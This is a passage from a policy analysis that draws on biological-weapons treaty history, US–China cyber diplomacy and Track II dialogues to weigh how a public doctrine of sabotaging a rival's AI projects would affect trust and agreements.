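The United States itself encouraged these suspicions. From 1965 the FBI and the Army ran a deception campaign to mislead Moscow about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969, Leitenberg writes, they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year.

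The Soviet leadership approved its expansion a few months later, so the messages could have influenced the decision. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. The deception is also absent from Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, but this is weak evidence because the earliest of them date from about fifteen years after the decision.

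In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas were more open to the possibility that the deception had an effect. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book, quotes them calling the deception "a horrendous mistake" and adds that it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. That is compatible with Leitenberg's later conclusion, since the messages could have strengthened a belief without changing a decision. Soviet suspicion also had a factual basis at first. Zilinskas cites a secret 1967 decree ordering preparations to match the American programme, which was real at the time.

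The deception probably did not cause the Soviet expansion, but it shows how easily a government can undercut its own promise. Nixon meant his promise, but two American agencies were telling Moscow the opposite without the National Security Council's knowledge. If an American president promised not to sabotage Chinese AI, the intelligence agencies would have to keep the promise and stop hinting that they might break it.

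### Visits to laboratories in the 1990s

In October 1989 the director of a major Soviet weapons institute defected to Britain. American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close its biological weapons programme. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme, according to Leitenberg, but repeatedly denied that it existed.

The pressure did produce some visits. British and American specialists toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and a Soviet team visited American sites that December. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, was on the Soviet team. He defected the following year and later wrote that the trip had convinced him the American programme was over. The trip did more to persuade him than Nixon's announcement and almost twenty years of a treaty had done, but it did not persuade his government to end its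 own programme.

Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to abolish it. After more defectors reported that the work was continuing, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Trilateral Statement that September. In it, Russia agreed to open its military biological laboratories. Visits to civilian sites in all three countries followed, but Russian negotiators stalled over the military ones, and the talks ended in 1996. Russia's three main military laboratories had still not opened to visits when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

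American and European aid programmes had more success. They paid to convert former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities to peaceful work, and their visitors could see what the scientists were doing. People who think interests matter more than threats would expect this result, since Russia's civilian laboratories gained something from letting outsiders in, while its generals could only lose by it.

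### The protocol that the United States rejected

Members of the convention also looked for a way to check that every member was complying. According to a United Nations document, a group of government experts had a mandate to find measures that could determine whether a state was making or keeping biological agents "of types and in quantities" that had no peaceful justification. In 1992 and 1993 the group examined 21 measures and found none that would be enough by itself.

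Negotiations on a protocol, a legally binding addition to the convention, began in 1995. Under the draft, members would declare relevant laboratories and accept visits to them, and investigations could follow when one member accused another. Its supporters wanted any government considering cheating to doubt that it could keep the work hidden, though they did not expect to catch every violator.

The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001 (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). The American negotiator argued in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that the draft would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and business secrets at risk. In terms of the transparency–security trade-off, the United States thought the inspections were too light to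 catch cheats but still too revealing to be safe. Other governments knew that it disliked the draft, but Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau write in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (2002) that few expected it to reject the whole negotiating format as well.

The United States had particular secrets to protect. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet, and that the Pentagon planned to make a genetically modified strain of anthrax to test its vaccine. American officials called the work defensive, and it may well have been, but a foreign inspector would have had trouble telling it from weapons research. The protocol might have failed even without American opposition, because some other governments would not agree without concessions that the United States and its allies disliked.

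### Declarations, and a proposal to use AI

Since 1987 members have instead been supposed to exchange yearly declarations. The forms cover high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease and, since 1991, past weapons programmes. In most years fewer than half of the members returned them, and the share passed half only in the 2020s. No international body checks whether the answers are true. The Soviet Union took part from the start but left out its weapons programme.

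In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an international effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. Such a system could plausibly compare declarations with scientific papers, trade records and satellite images, and flag discrepancies for people to investigate. But it could not show what happens inside a closed laboratory, and Moscow and Beijing would want to know who had trained it. The convention also gives nobody the right to visit a site that the system flagged.

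In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, and it has put verification back on the agenda. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, describes the group's August 2026 meeting. The American delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. The reports mention no American proposal for an AI system, though most of the bargaining over verification took place in private.

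By the end of that session the delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of their draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Any member can block the report, and if it fails, the agreed parts lapse too. The draft would create two new bodies, one for scientific advice and one for international assistance, and a further group to discuss verification, but it contains no inspection system. The working group has five days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

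When the August session opened, the only working paper was from Iran, which wanted to ban attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities. Iran has often obstructed the working group, and the paper may have been partly propaganda. But a government whose universities and nuclear plants have been bombed will predictably raise the subject in other negotiations, and China might do the same if someone sabotaged its data centres.

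### The accusations over laboratories in Ukraine

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia claimed that the United States was developing biological weapons there. The laboratories Russia named did exist, and they received American funding under a programme that began by securing dangerous materials left over from the Soviet Union. The Intercept (2022) reported that ten Russian biologists, some still living in Russia, examined the documents that Russia's defence ministry offered as proof and found that they described fairly harmless collections of pathogens for public health research. *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (Leitenberg, 2021) lists more than twenty years of false Russian allegations, many of them about American-backed laboratories in other countries.

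Despite the biologists' findings, Russia called a formal consultation under the convention. It closed in September 2022 without agreement, and Russia then asked the UN Security Council to set up an investigation. China was the only other member to vote for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. In August 2026 Russia was still pressing the working group to consider its proposal on military laboratories abroad.

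Inspections would probably not have stopped Moscow's accusations, since it seems to have wanted a justification for its war more than an answer. They could have helped the ten governments that abstained, which had to choose between the two rivals' claims. An AI agreement without verification would invite similar accusations. Beijing could claim that an American company was running a forbidden project in a data centre in the Gulf, and Washington would have no accepted way to disprove it.

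### The Tianjin guidelines

Chinese and American experts have nevertheless produced useful guidance together. In 2021 Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of the world's science academies, published the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten principles for scientists' codes of conduct. They cover topics including assessing an experiment's risks before starting it, training students and taking care over what to publish. The World Health Organization cited the guidelines in its 2022 guidance on responsible research.

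The guidelines required very little of either government. They gave nobody access to a laboratory and let each country write its own rules, much as a shared method for testing AI models would. Yet they have met resistance within the convention. An earlier version of the working group's draft report would have endorsed them, and a later one merely "acknowledged" them. In August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the sentence, CBW Events reports, while China said that "acknowledge" was as far as it could go. The American objection may have had more to do with China's sponsorship than with the ten principles, which are hard to disagree with. The dispute has denied the guidelines official standing, but scientists can still follow them.

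### Renunciation, secrecy and trust

The history gives fair support to the idea that public renunciation helped form a norm against biological weapons. After 1972, governments that wanted such weapons had to hide them. Zilinskas reports that Moscow classified its programme even more highly than its nuclear weapons, because the programme was about to become illegal. CBW Events gives the convention much of the credit for biological weapons not spreading as widely as many had feared. But the norm did not stop the largest violator, and Nixon's renunciation did not make Moscow trust him.

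A second idea, that hidden conduct damaged trust more than stated doctrine did, is harder to test, because hardly any government has had an open doctrine on biological weapons since 1972. The closest example is an article by Vladimir Putin from early 2012, which listed "genetic" weapons among those Russia should develop. Leitenberg treated this as one of three main concerns about Russia, along with the closed military laboratories and the failure of the trilateral talks. Putin's words and the lack of outside access to the laboratories each made the other more worrying. Covert American hacking and an American doctrine of sabotaging Chinese AI would compound each other in the same way.

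The damage from secret programmes also comes late. The Soviet programme hurt Western trust mostly after 1989, when defectors' accounts of it discredited almost twenty years of assurances at once. Covert sabotage of a Chinese training run might likewise go unnoticed for years and, once revealed, cast doubt on every earlier American promise. A public doctrine would damage trust as soon as it was announced. The Ukrainian case shows that even a false accusation can do lasting damage if there is no agreed way to check it. On this evidence, covert sabotage would probably damage trust more than a public doctrine, but only if it were discovered.

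AI differs from biological weapons in ways that mostly make a similar norm less likely. The weapons Nixon gave up had no commercial market, and the convention left the drug industry free to grow, whereas advanced AI is itself the product that companies sell. Disease weapons also disgust people, which is partly why Voroshilov's colleagues found his boast embarrassing. Few people feel that way about a large data centre. The public might more easily be disgusted by particular acts, such as cutting off a hospital's computers to slow a rival's AI.

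The main advantage AI diplomacy has over biological weapons diplomacy is that the largest AI projects are easier to see. Western intelligence on the Soviet biological weapons programme in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value", according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, although the programme involved dozens of sites. A country could not hide the largest AI data centres for long, but it could much more easily hide preparations to sabotage them. Nixon could let journalists watch the Army destroy its biological weapons stocks, but a government that renounced AI sabotage would keep its hackers for spying and war, so its rival could judge the promise only by whether attacks happened.

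## What cyber diplomacy shows

Russia first brought the security of computer networks before the United Nations in 1998. Governments have negotiated over rules for cyberspace ever since while breaking into each other's networks, and since 2018 the United States has openly declared a policy, called "defend forward", of disrupting opponents' hacking at its source. This openness makes cyber diplomacy a closer precedent for AI than biological weapons diplomacy, which has almost no examples of an openly declared doctrine. The American policy is still milder than a doctrine of AI sabotage would be, because it targets hackers who threaten the United States, not a rival's technological progress.

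### Stuxnet and the Snowden disclosures

Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm in June 2010. It had changed the speed of uranium centrifuges at Natanz until some of them broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Journalists and researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally acknowledged it. Stuxnet resembles the kind of AI sabotage described under MAIM, since it damaged a strategic project from inside without an obvious attack.

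The UN talks continued even after The New York Times reported in June 2012 that President Obama had ordered the operation against Iran. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a UN group of experts from fifteen countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed a year later that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace. Iran was not in the group, so it could not block the text.

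Iran's response to Stuxnet was mixed. It more than doubled its installed centrifuges between 2010 and 2013, but in 2015 it signed a nuclear deal that included inspections. Iran probably signed mainly to get relief from sanctions. Still, Stuxnet had not made an agreement with inspections impossible. That may be partly because Washington had never announced a policy of sabotage, so Iranian leaders could sign without seeming to give in to one.

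In June 2013, as Obama was about to confront Xi over Chinese hackers stealing American companies' secrets, newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA). Some of them described American spying on China. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by FireEye, a security company that tracked the hackers, notes that the disclosures drew attention to American spying and weakened Washington's leverage. The disclosures gave Beijing a better argument, but it still took part in the first meeting of a new US–China working group on cyber issues that July.

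### The indictments of 2014

China suspended the cyber working group with the United States over a different issue. On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. China's foreign ministry reacted barely an hour later, The Hindu reported, and suspended the group's activities. It blamed an American "lack of sincerity", according to China Daily's *China suspends cyber working group activities with US* (2014). It also summoned the American ambassador and described China as the victim of "severe US cybertheft" (DW's *China summons US ambassador over cyberspying charges* (2014)).

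The damage may have spread beyond officials. In *Suspension of cyber group will affect Sino-US talks*, Cao (2014) quoted an unnamed Chinese network security expert who thought it was a bad time for the two countries' cybersecurity institutes to hold conferences.

That month the American government had publicly charged Chinese military officers with crimes, while neither country's hacking had changed, as far as outsiders knew. Critics of sabotage threats can fairly cite this case, since an official doctrine would also be a public act of government that Beijing could hardly ignore. But official accusations do not always disrupt talks. In September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying AI models, and the AI talks went ahead. In that case, however, no soldiers were criminally charged, and Xi was about to visit the White House.

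### The 2015 agreement on commercial spying

Sixteen months after the walkout, Beijing signed an agreement on commercial hacking, the subject of the indictments. News reports in August and September 2015 had said that Washington was preparing sanctions on Chinese individuals and companies over hacking. A week before Xi's visit, Obama told business leaders that the coming measures would "put significant strains on the bilateral relationship" if the problem continued. On 25 September the two presidents agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. They did not promise to stop spying for national security.

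This case gives some support to the view that threats produce agreements. The president publicly threatened sanctions, and an agreement followed within days. But the threat of sanctions was much easier to accept than a threat of sabotage would be. Sanctions are legal under American law and destroy nothing, and Beijing could avoid them by ending a specific practice that it had always denied.

It is less certain whether the agreement changed behaviour. FireEye studied 72 groups of hackers that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016 it found 262 successful intrusions, 182 of them into American organisations' networks. The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). But it had already fallen to ten just before the presidents'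 agreement, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. On these numbers, roughly nine-tenths of the fall came before the agreement.

FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, soon after the indictments. It credits American pressure, private companies' exposure of Chinese hackers, and Xi's military reforms, which brought hacking units under tighter control and discouraged officers from using them for private gain. These causes overlap in time, and FireEye does not try to separate them. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* concludes that the agreement "locked in a trend" that was already well under way. That fits the idea that interests matter most, since a government can easily promise what it has already decided to do.

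FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so its figures would also have fallen if hackers had become better at hiding. Its monthly totals included intrusions that had begun earlier, so part of the decline may reflect victims finding and removing old intruders. Some of the effort had moved to Asia, where Chinese operations against political and military targets increased as espionage against American companies declined, according to Lawfare.

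For about two years the agreement seems to have helped the wider relationship. An American official told Fortune (2016) that follow-up talks in June 2016 went well, although Washington was not yet ready to say that China was fully complying. China sent senior leaders even though the American homeland security secretary had to withdraw after a mass shooting in Orlando. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* found that much of the anger over hacking had faded. China made similar promises to Britain and Australia.

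The intrusions then increased again, though no one measured the increase as precisely as FireEye had measured the earlier decline. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative accused China of continuing to steal from American companies' networks, and in November Rob Joyce, a senior NSA adviser, said that China was well outside the agreement. By then the two countries were in a trade war, which had removed much of China's reason to please Washington. The US doctrine of "defend forward" became public only in September 2018, after the first of these accusations, so it cannot have caused the breach of the agreement.

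Nobody needed to inspect Chinese facilities to check compliance with the agreement, because the thefts left traces in the victims' networks and private security companies were already looking for them. An AI treaty would lack this advantage, though a ban on AI sabotage could use the same method, with each side watching its own data centres for intruders. Motive would be hard to establish, because an intruder in an AI developer's network might be there to copy a model or to ruin one. The agreement raised a similar difficulty. FireEye found that some stolen information, such as navigation technology, could serve either military or commercial purposes, which made it hard to say whether a theft broke the promise.

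### The UN norms and the failure of 2017

In 2015 another UN expert group agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave. The United States had promoted four of them: states should not interfere with each other's critical infrastructure, should not target the teams that respond to computer emergencies, should help other countries investigate attacks, and are responsible for attacks from their own territory.

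In December that year hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, though Moscow denies involvement. Russia had belonged to the expert group behind the norm against attacking infrastructure. Most governments went on citing the norm, but it had given little protection to a country already in conflict with one of the states that backed it.

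By early 2017 the United States wanted to consolidate the existing cyber norms before adding more. The American negotiator, Michele Markoff, said there was no need for "a continual norms machine" (Defense One, *The US Does An About-Face on New Cyber Norms*, 2017). She wanted the next expert group to spell out how international law applies to cyberspace, but the talks collapsed over that question in June.

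ESIL's *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* explains that the dispute centred on paragraph 34 of the draft report and on three bodies of law. The law of self-defence covers the use of force against an armed attack. The law of countermeasures lets a wronged state take normally unlawful steps to make the wrongdoer stop. International humanitarian law limits what soldiers may do in war. Markoff (2017), in *Explanation of Position*, argued that clear statements on all three would reduce the risk of conflict, because states would know which responses the law allows and which it forbids.

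Cuba's representative read the same paragraph as a licence to attack. In *Declaration by Miguel Rodríguez, Representative of Cuba* (2017), he objected that it would turn cyberspace into "a theater of military operations" and legitimise punishment by any state that claimed to be a victim. He also rejected treating the malicious use of computers as an "armed attack" under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Russia and China reportedly rejected the text as well (Just Security, *International Cyber Law Politicized*, 2017).

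This failure arose from a dispute over when a state may strike back, which a public doctrine has to declare, and not from any particular operation. A worse international climate also contributed, as The Cipher Brief points out, and states that disliked any legal limits may have used the fear of militarisation as an excuse, as Markoff suspected. Still, MIRI's draft treaty, which also relies on Article 51, would probably provoke a stronger form of the same objection, because training a model looks even less like an armed attack than hacking does.

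### Defend forward and the agreements of 2021

In September 2018 the Pentagon announced that it would "defend forward" to disrupt malicious cyber activity at its source, including activity well short of armed conflict. This meant that American operators would enter foreign networks and interfere with hackers there, without waiting for an attack on the United States. In the same month the White House promised in its *National Cyber Strategy* (2018) to deter and "if necessary, punish" those who used cyber tools maliciously. The strategy listed norms of responsible behaviour alongside deterrence (Becker's Hospital Review, *President Trump releases national cybersecurity strategy*), so Washington evidently saw no contradiction between the two.

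Later, around the November 2018 elections, the American military's hacking force, Cyber Command, reportedly cut a Russian propaganda organisation's internet access. In 2019 it reportedly launched a cyberattack on Iranian intelligence after Iran shot down an American drone.

The UN process split in two that winter. The United States backed a new expert group, while Russia backed a working group open to all members. This division had more to do with the failure of 2017 than with the new doctrine, and it did not last. The working group adopted a report by consensus at its session of 8–12 March 2021 (United Nations, *Compendium of statements in explanation of position on the final report*, 2021). The expert group adopted its report on 28 May, according to UNODA (2021), the UN disarmament office. Days before the March session, Microsoft had announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were exploiting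 flaws in its email software, which tens of thousands of organisations used.

The 2021 reports mostly reaffirmed what states had already accepted, but made some progress on the 2017 dispute. The experts noted that humanitarian law applies in armed conflict, and added that recalling its principles did not legitimise or encourage conflict. So two and a half years of an openly aggressive American doctrine did not prevent agreement on a text, even on a legal question close to that doctrine. However, Cuba was not in the 2021 expert group.

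### Whether persistent operations build rules

The doctrine's defenders go further and argue that such operations can create rules that negotiation could not. In *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* (2018), Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argue that rivals who constantly meet in each other's networks learn from experience what the other will tolerate. If one side always responds to one kind of intrusion and ignores another, both sides learn where the boundary lies.

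Their main evidence is that states have shown restraint. Hardly any of the many cyber operations states have carried out over decades caused deaths or destruction on the scale of an armed attack. Fischerkeller and Harknett see this as an unspoken agreement to compete below that level. ECFR's *The UN GGE is dead*, written after the talks collapsed in 2017, similarly argued that rules would have to grow from the bottom up and that violations must be punished.

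Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, doubted this in a 2019 article on the implications of persistent engagement. An opponent may see American "defence" inside its networks as aggression and hack more in response, with each side's actions provoking the other's. Healey and Robert Jervis, whose work on the security dilemma underlies much of the criticism of MAIM, argued in *The Escalation Inversion* (2020) that cyber operations may relieve pressure in calm periods but add to it in a crisis. If so, the long record of restraint would be a poor guide to how states would act in a crisis.

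The critics' best evidence comes from Iran. From 2012 its hackers repeatedly knocked American banks' websites offline. A leaked American intelligence memo from 2013 described the attacks as retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear programme. If Iran learned a rule from Stuxnet, it was that retaliating against civilian targets was acceptable.

Neither side has the evidence to settle the argument. The absence of cyber war does not prove that tacit rules exist, because nuclear weapons and the ordinary fear of war could also explain it. The critics cannot show how many Chinese or Russian operations would have happened without the American doctrine. But the defenders' theory can be checked against events, because it predicts that rivals will come to observe roughly the same limits, and they have not done so on critical infrastructure.

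The dispute is directly relevant to MAIM because Hendrycks and Khoja also expect limited sabotage to show a rival where a red line is. Cyber operators have had many more chances to send such signals than AI saboteurs would get.

### Volt Typhoon and the Geneva meeting

In May 2023 Microsoft and several governments exposed Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American infrastructure. Its targets included ports, water utilities and airports. The hackers positioned themselves for a future conflict without causing any disruption, according to Cyber Daily's *China admits to being behind Volt Typhoon cyber activity* (2025). American agencies said in February 2024 that the hackers had been inside some networks for at least five years. The campaign therefore began around the time defend forward was published, or earlier, so the dates do not show whether Beijing was responding to the doctrine.

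In public, China denied everything and accused the United States in return. Its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published reports in 2024 claiming that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group that Washington had falsely presented as a Chinese state operation. In 2022 the centre had accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people as NSA agents and accused them of attacking computer systems during the Asian Winter Games. That October China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps the country's official time. The Chinese accusations included less public technical evidence than Western reports on Volt Typhoon, but after Edward Snowden's leaks nobody could dismiss them merely because they concerned American spying.

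At a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024, however, Chinese officials linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*. The remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the American delegation took them as an admission. Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* adds that the Americans were startled, since Chinese officials had usually blamed criminals. According to SC Media's *US critical infrastructure attacks reportedly acknowledged by China*, American officials saw the intrusions as an attempt to deter the United States from supporting Taiwan, and the delegations also discussed Salt Typhoon, a separate campaign against American telephone companies.

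This account comes from unnamed people on the American side, and the Chinese officials may not have meant what their listeners heard. If the account is right, Beijing privately made something close to a sabotage threat by letting Washington understand that it could damage American infrastructure, which it would not say in public. The Americans stayed in the meeting, which suggests that officials can discuss such threats without ending a dialogue.

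It also shows how hard it is to keep a threat both private and clear. Even in a closed meeting, the message was vague enough that some listeners may have missed it, and newspapers reported it within four months. A government might hope to warn a rival privately about an AI red line to spare both leaders embarrassment at home, but it could not count on the warning staying secret for long.

### A permanent UN forum and the blackout in Caracas

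Three months after that leak, on 11 July 2025, the United States, China and Russia joined a consensus to set up the first permanent UN body on cyber security, the Global Mechanism. In *Global Cyber Security*, Meyer (2026), a former Canadian diplomat, considers the decision a major outcome but warns that rivalry between the great powers has outpaced work on norms. Statements in the UN's *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025) show that the hacking disputes had little effect on the final decision. The United States dissociated itself from only four paragraphs of the report, over references to gender and the UN's development goals. China joined ten other countries in a statement that accepted the report but regretted the lack of progress towards binding rules.

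Iran signed that joint statement too, less than three weeks after American aircraft bombed its nuclear sites and while it was shutting out nuclear inspectors. Agreeing to the UN text did not reveal anything that would help an attacker find targets.

The new body inherited a directory of contact points, launched in May 2024, that governments can use to reach one another after a cyber incident. Russia proposed the directory and calls it the first universal confidence-building measure in the field.

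On 3 January 2026 much of Caracas lost power as American forces arrived to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Trump said the city's lights had gone out "due to a certain expertise we have". General Dan Caine, America's top military officer, said Cyber Command had helped prepare the way. The American public rarely hears about such operations, especially ones that may have disrupted civilian infrastructure (Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026)).

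Hackers may not have caused the blackout. In RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, Louise Marie Hurel notes that Venezuela's grid had been failing for years and that the Americans may have used jamming aircraft and bombs designed to short-circuit power lines. Brumfield reports in *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* that images from the city show serious physical damage to at least three substations. Trump's hint mattered more for diplomacy than the cause of the blackout did. Hurel writes that most governments do not disclose offensive cyber operations, and that Cyber Command first acknowledged one, against the Islamic State, only in 2016.

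Two months later, the new US cyber strategy called the operators used against Iran and Venezuela "the best in the world" (Johnson, in *New White House cyber strategy calls for aggressively confronting adversaries*). It promised to defeat adversaries "before they breach our networks", and the White House (2026) said it was addressing adversaries as well as Americans. The Congressional Research Service saw signs of a more aggressive posture, including a suggestion that private companies might attack foreign hackers, though the government had released few details.

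On 4 May Wang Lei, the Chinese foreign ministry's cyber coordinator, told a conference in Geneva that "a certain country" had openly claimed to have damaged others' critical infrastructure by cyber means. He called this a sign that "the taboo of cyber warfare has been broken", and added that AI makes miscalculation more likely by shortening the time for responding to attacks (Wang (2026), in *Remarks of MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs Wang Lei*). His remarks are official evidence that American openness about sabotage troubles Beijing, as well as the sabotage itself. The complaint also served China's interests, given what its own hackers had done in American ports and water utilities. China had already called cyberspace a "new battlefield" the previous October, before the raid on Caracas (Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*).

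In the same speech, ten days before Trump's dinner with Xi in Beijing, Wang said that China was open to a cyber dialogue with the United States. He also wanted the Global Mechanism to discuss how AI affects cyber security. In July the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) repeated the complaint about the broken taboo and proposed global standards for testing the risks of large AI models. Chinese diplomats still supported shared safety standards despite their anger over sabotage, at least in public statements.

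The Global Mechanism has made a slow start, mostly for procedural reasons. At its organisational session in March, Iran and Russia wanted changes to the agenda, and the meeting ended without agreement on those changes or on who would help lead the working groups (Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*). Most countries wanted to put the existing norms into practice, while only China stressed that developing them further was equally important (Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*). Before the July session, outside organisations complained of an "unprecedented" number of objections to their taking part (statement published by Global Partners Digital, 2026).

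The session, from 20 to 24 July, covered threats, law, norms and help for poorer countries. Russia again pressed for binding agreements and improvements to the contact directory, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian account. Zimbabwe praised the directory as one of the most practical achievements so far and asked for more practice exercises, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). The working groups meet from 7 to 11 December.

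### Agreeing on texts and keeping to them

Diplomats have been much better at agreeing on cyber norms than their governments have been at following them. They still reached consensus after Stuxnet, the Snowden disclosures, the defend forward doctrine, Volt Typhoon and Trump's boast about Caracas. In 2017 they failed to agree on a text that had to say when a state may strike back. Over the same years, Russia and China hacked infrastructure that the agreed norms were supposed to protect, and the United States hinted that it had done so too.

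Governments can sign cyber norms and still break them because the norms are voluntary, nobody checks compliance, and refusing to sign would hurt a government more than signing and ignoring the text. The 2015 US–China agreement on commercial spying worked somewhat better. It covered one practice, victims could count the breaches, and the United States had threatened a specific penalty. But it lasted only while both governments had other reasons to want good relations.

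A public doctrine of AI sabotage would therefore probably not stop Washington and Beijing from issuing joint statements on AI, or even from agreeing to an incident channel. It would be much more likely to undermine compliance afterwards, such as reporting an accident promptly or leaving the other side's power stations alone. Each government could cite the doctrine to excuse its own breaches, and would expect breaches from the other. The cyber record does not prove that a doctrine would have this effect, because governments broke their promises before defend forward existed. But it gives no reason to treat a signed text as evidence that the doctrine was harmless.

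Public threats of sabotage would also put some diplomatic texts at risk. China's July paper proposes that no country should use cyber means to sabotage another's critical infrastructure, which it defines to include energy and the defence industry. The United States could sign such a rule while quietly keeping the ability to break it, as governments have done with the 2015 norms, but it could hardly sign while publicly threatening to cut the power to a Chinese data centre.

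## What unofficial dialogues have achieved

Private experts can discuss a rule years before their governments are willing to sign it, and they can talk about a threat without appearing to give in to it. American and Chinese experts have been meeting to discuss AI since at least 2019. If public threats of sabotage spoil relations, these Track II talks might show the damage early, because attendance is voluntary. How much that would matter depends on whether governments listen to the participants, and most of the good evidence on whether they do comes from the Cold War.

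### Scientists and the missile defence treaty

Since 1957 the Pugwash Conferences have brought together scientists from rival countries to discuss nuclear weapons. In the 1960s American participants tried to persuade their Soviet colleagues of the counterintuitive idea that defences against nuclear missiles could make both superpowers less safe. The cheapest answer to a defence is to build enough extra warheads to overwhelm it, so defences speed up the arms race. They also make it more tempting to strike first in a crisis. For example, if each side had 1,000 warheads and a defence that could stop 200, the defence would be little help against a full attack. But a side that struck first and destroyed all but 150 of the other's warheads could stop everything the victim fired back.

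According to von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, American scientists proposed to Soviet colleagues in 1964 that a treaty should limit missile defences. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of their arguments that January but more sympathetic later in the year, after further informal meetings. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected President Johnson's case for limits in June 1967, but in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each only two defended sites.

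In *Communicators in the Cold War*, Kubbig (1996) gives scientists much of the credit for a radical change in Moscow's position on missile defence. In his account, large conferences opened the way, but persuading Moscow also required a smaller US–Soviet study group, led on the American side by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty.

Rani Martin, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, finds strong evidence that the meetings changed Soviet scientists' minds, and the scientists could hardly have had such conversations anywhere else. Some of them knew Soviet leaders or had superiors who did, but there is very little direct evidence of what they told those leaders. Brezhnev also wanted an arms control success to improve relations with Washington, and his technical advisers may have concluded that missile defences would not work, in which case he was giving up very little.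 Martin considers it about equally likely that the scientists' arguments were crucial and that the leaders would have agreed to limits without them.

Historians may never settle this. Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) lists the privacy of the conferences among the obstacles to studying them, and few Soviet documents are available. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) gives a reason to be cautious about the treaty itself, since states often negotiate over weapons to gain an advantage while talking about peace. A Soviet leader could have repeated the scientists' arguments because they were useful, without believing them.

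Still, the case shows that experts can discuss a rival's most threatening plans while the threat remains. The Soviet armed forces were still preparing to strike first in a crisis when Soviet scientists began to hear why that was dangerous. By monitoring its own delegation, the Soviet government even helped to spread the ideas. Political leaders noticed when a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about missile defence at a 1967 conference.

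The same kind of discussion would suit MAIM, under which protection could also be provocative. Mazarr objects that MAIM depends on each side being able to attack first, and Chinese and American experts could usefully debate whether that objection is fatal.

### Fourteen rounds between Brookings and Tsinghua

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019, according to Xiao and colleagues. The two sides met in neutral countries with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. By January 2025, Colin Kahl, who had been under secretary of defense for policy under President Biden, was leading the American delegation. Brookings presented the work of both groups at a public event that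 month (Brookings 2025).

Most people in such dialogues come from foreign policy or the military, and China-US Focus published a complaint that the dialogues include too few engineers and industry representatives. This mix of participants makes it easier to reach officials, but harder to discuss how an AI agent escapes from a test or what a monitoring device would reveal.

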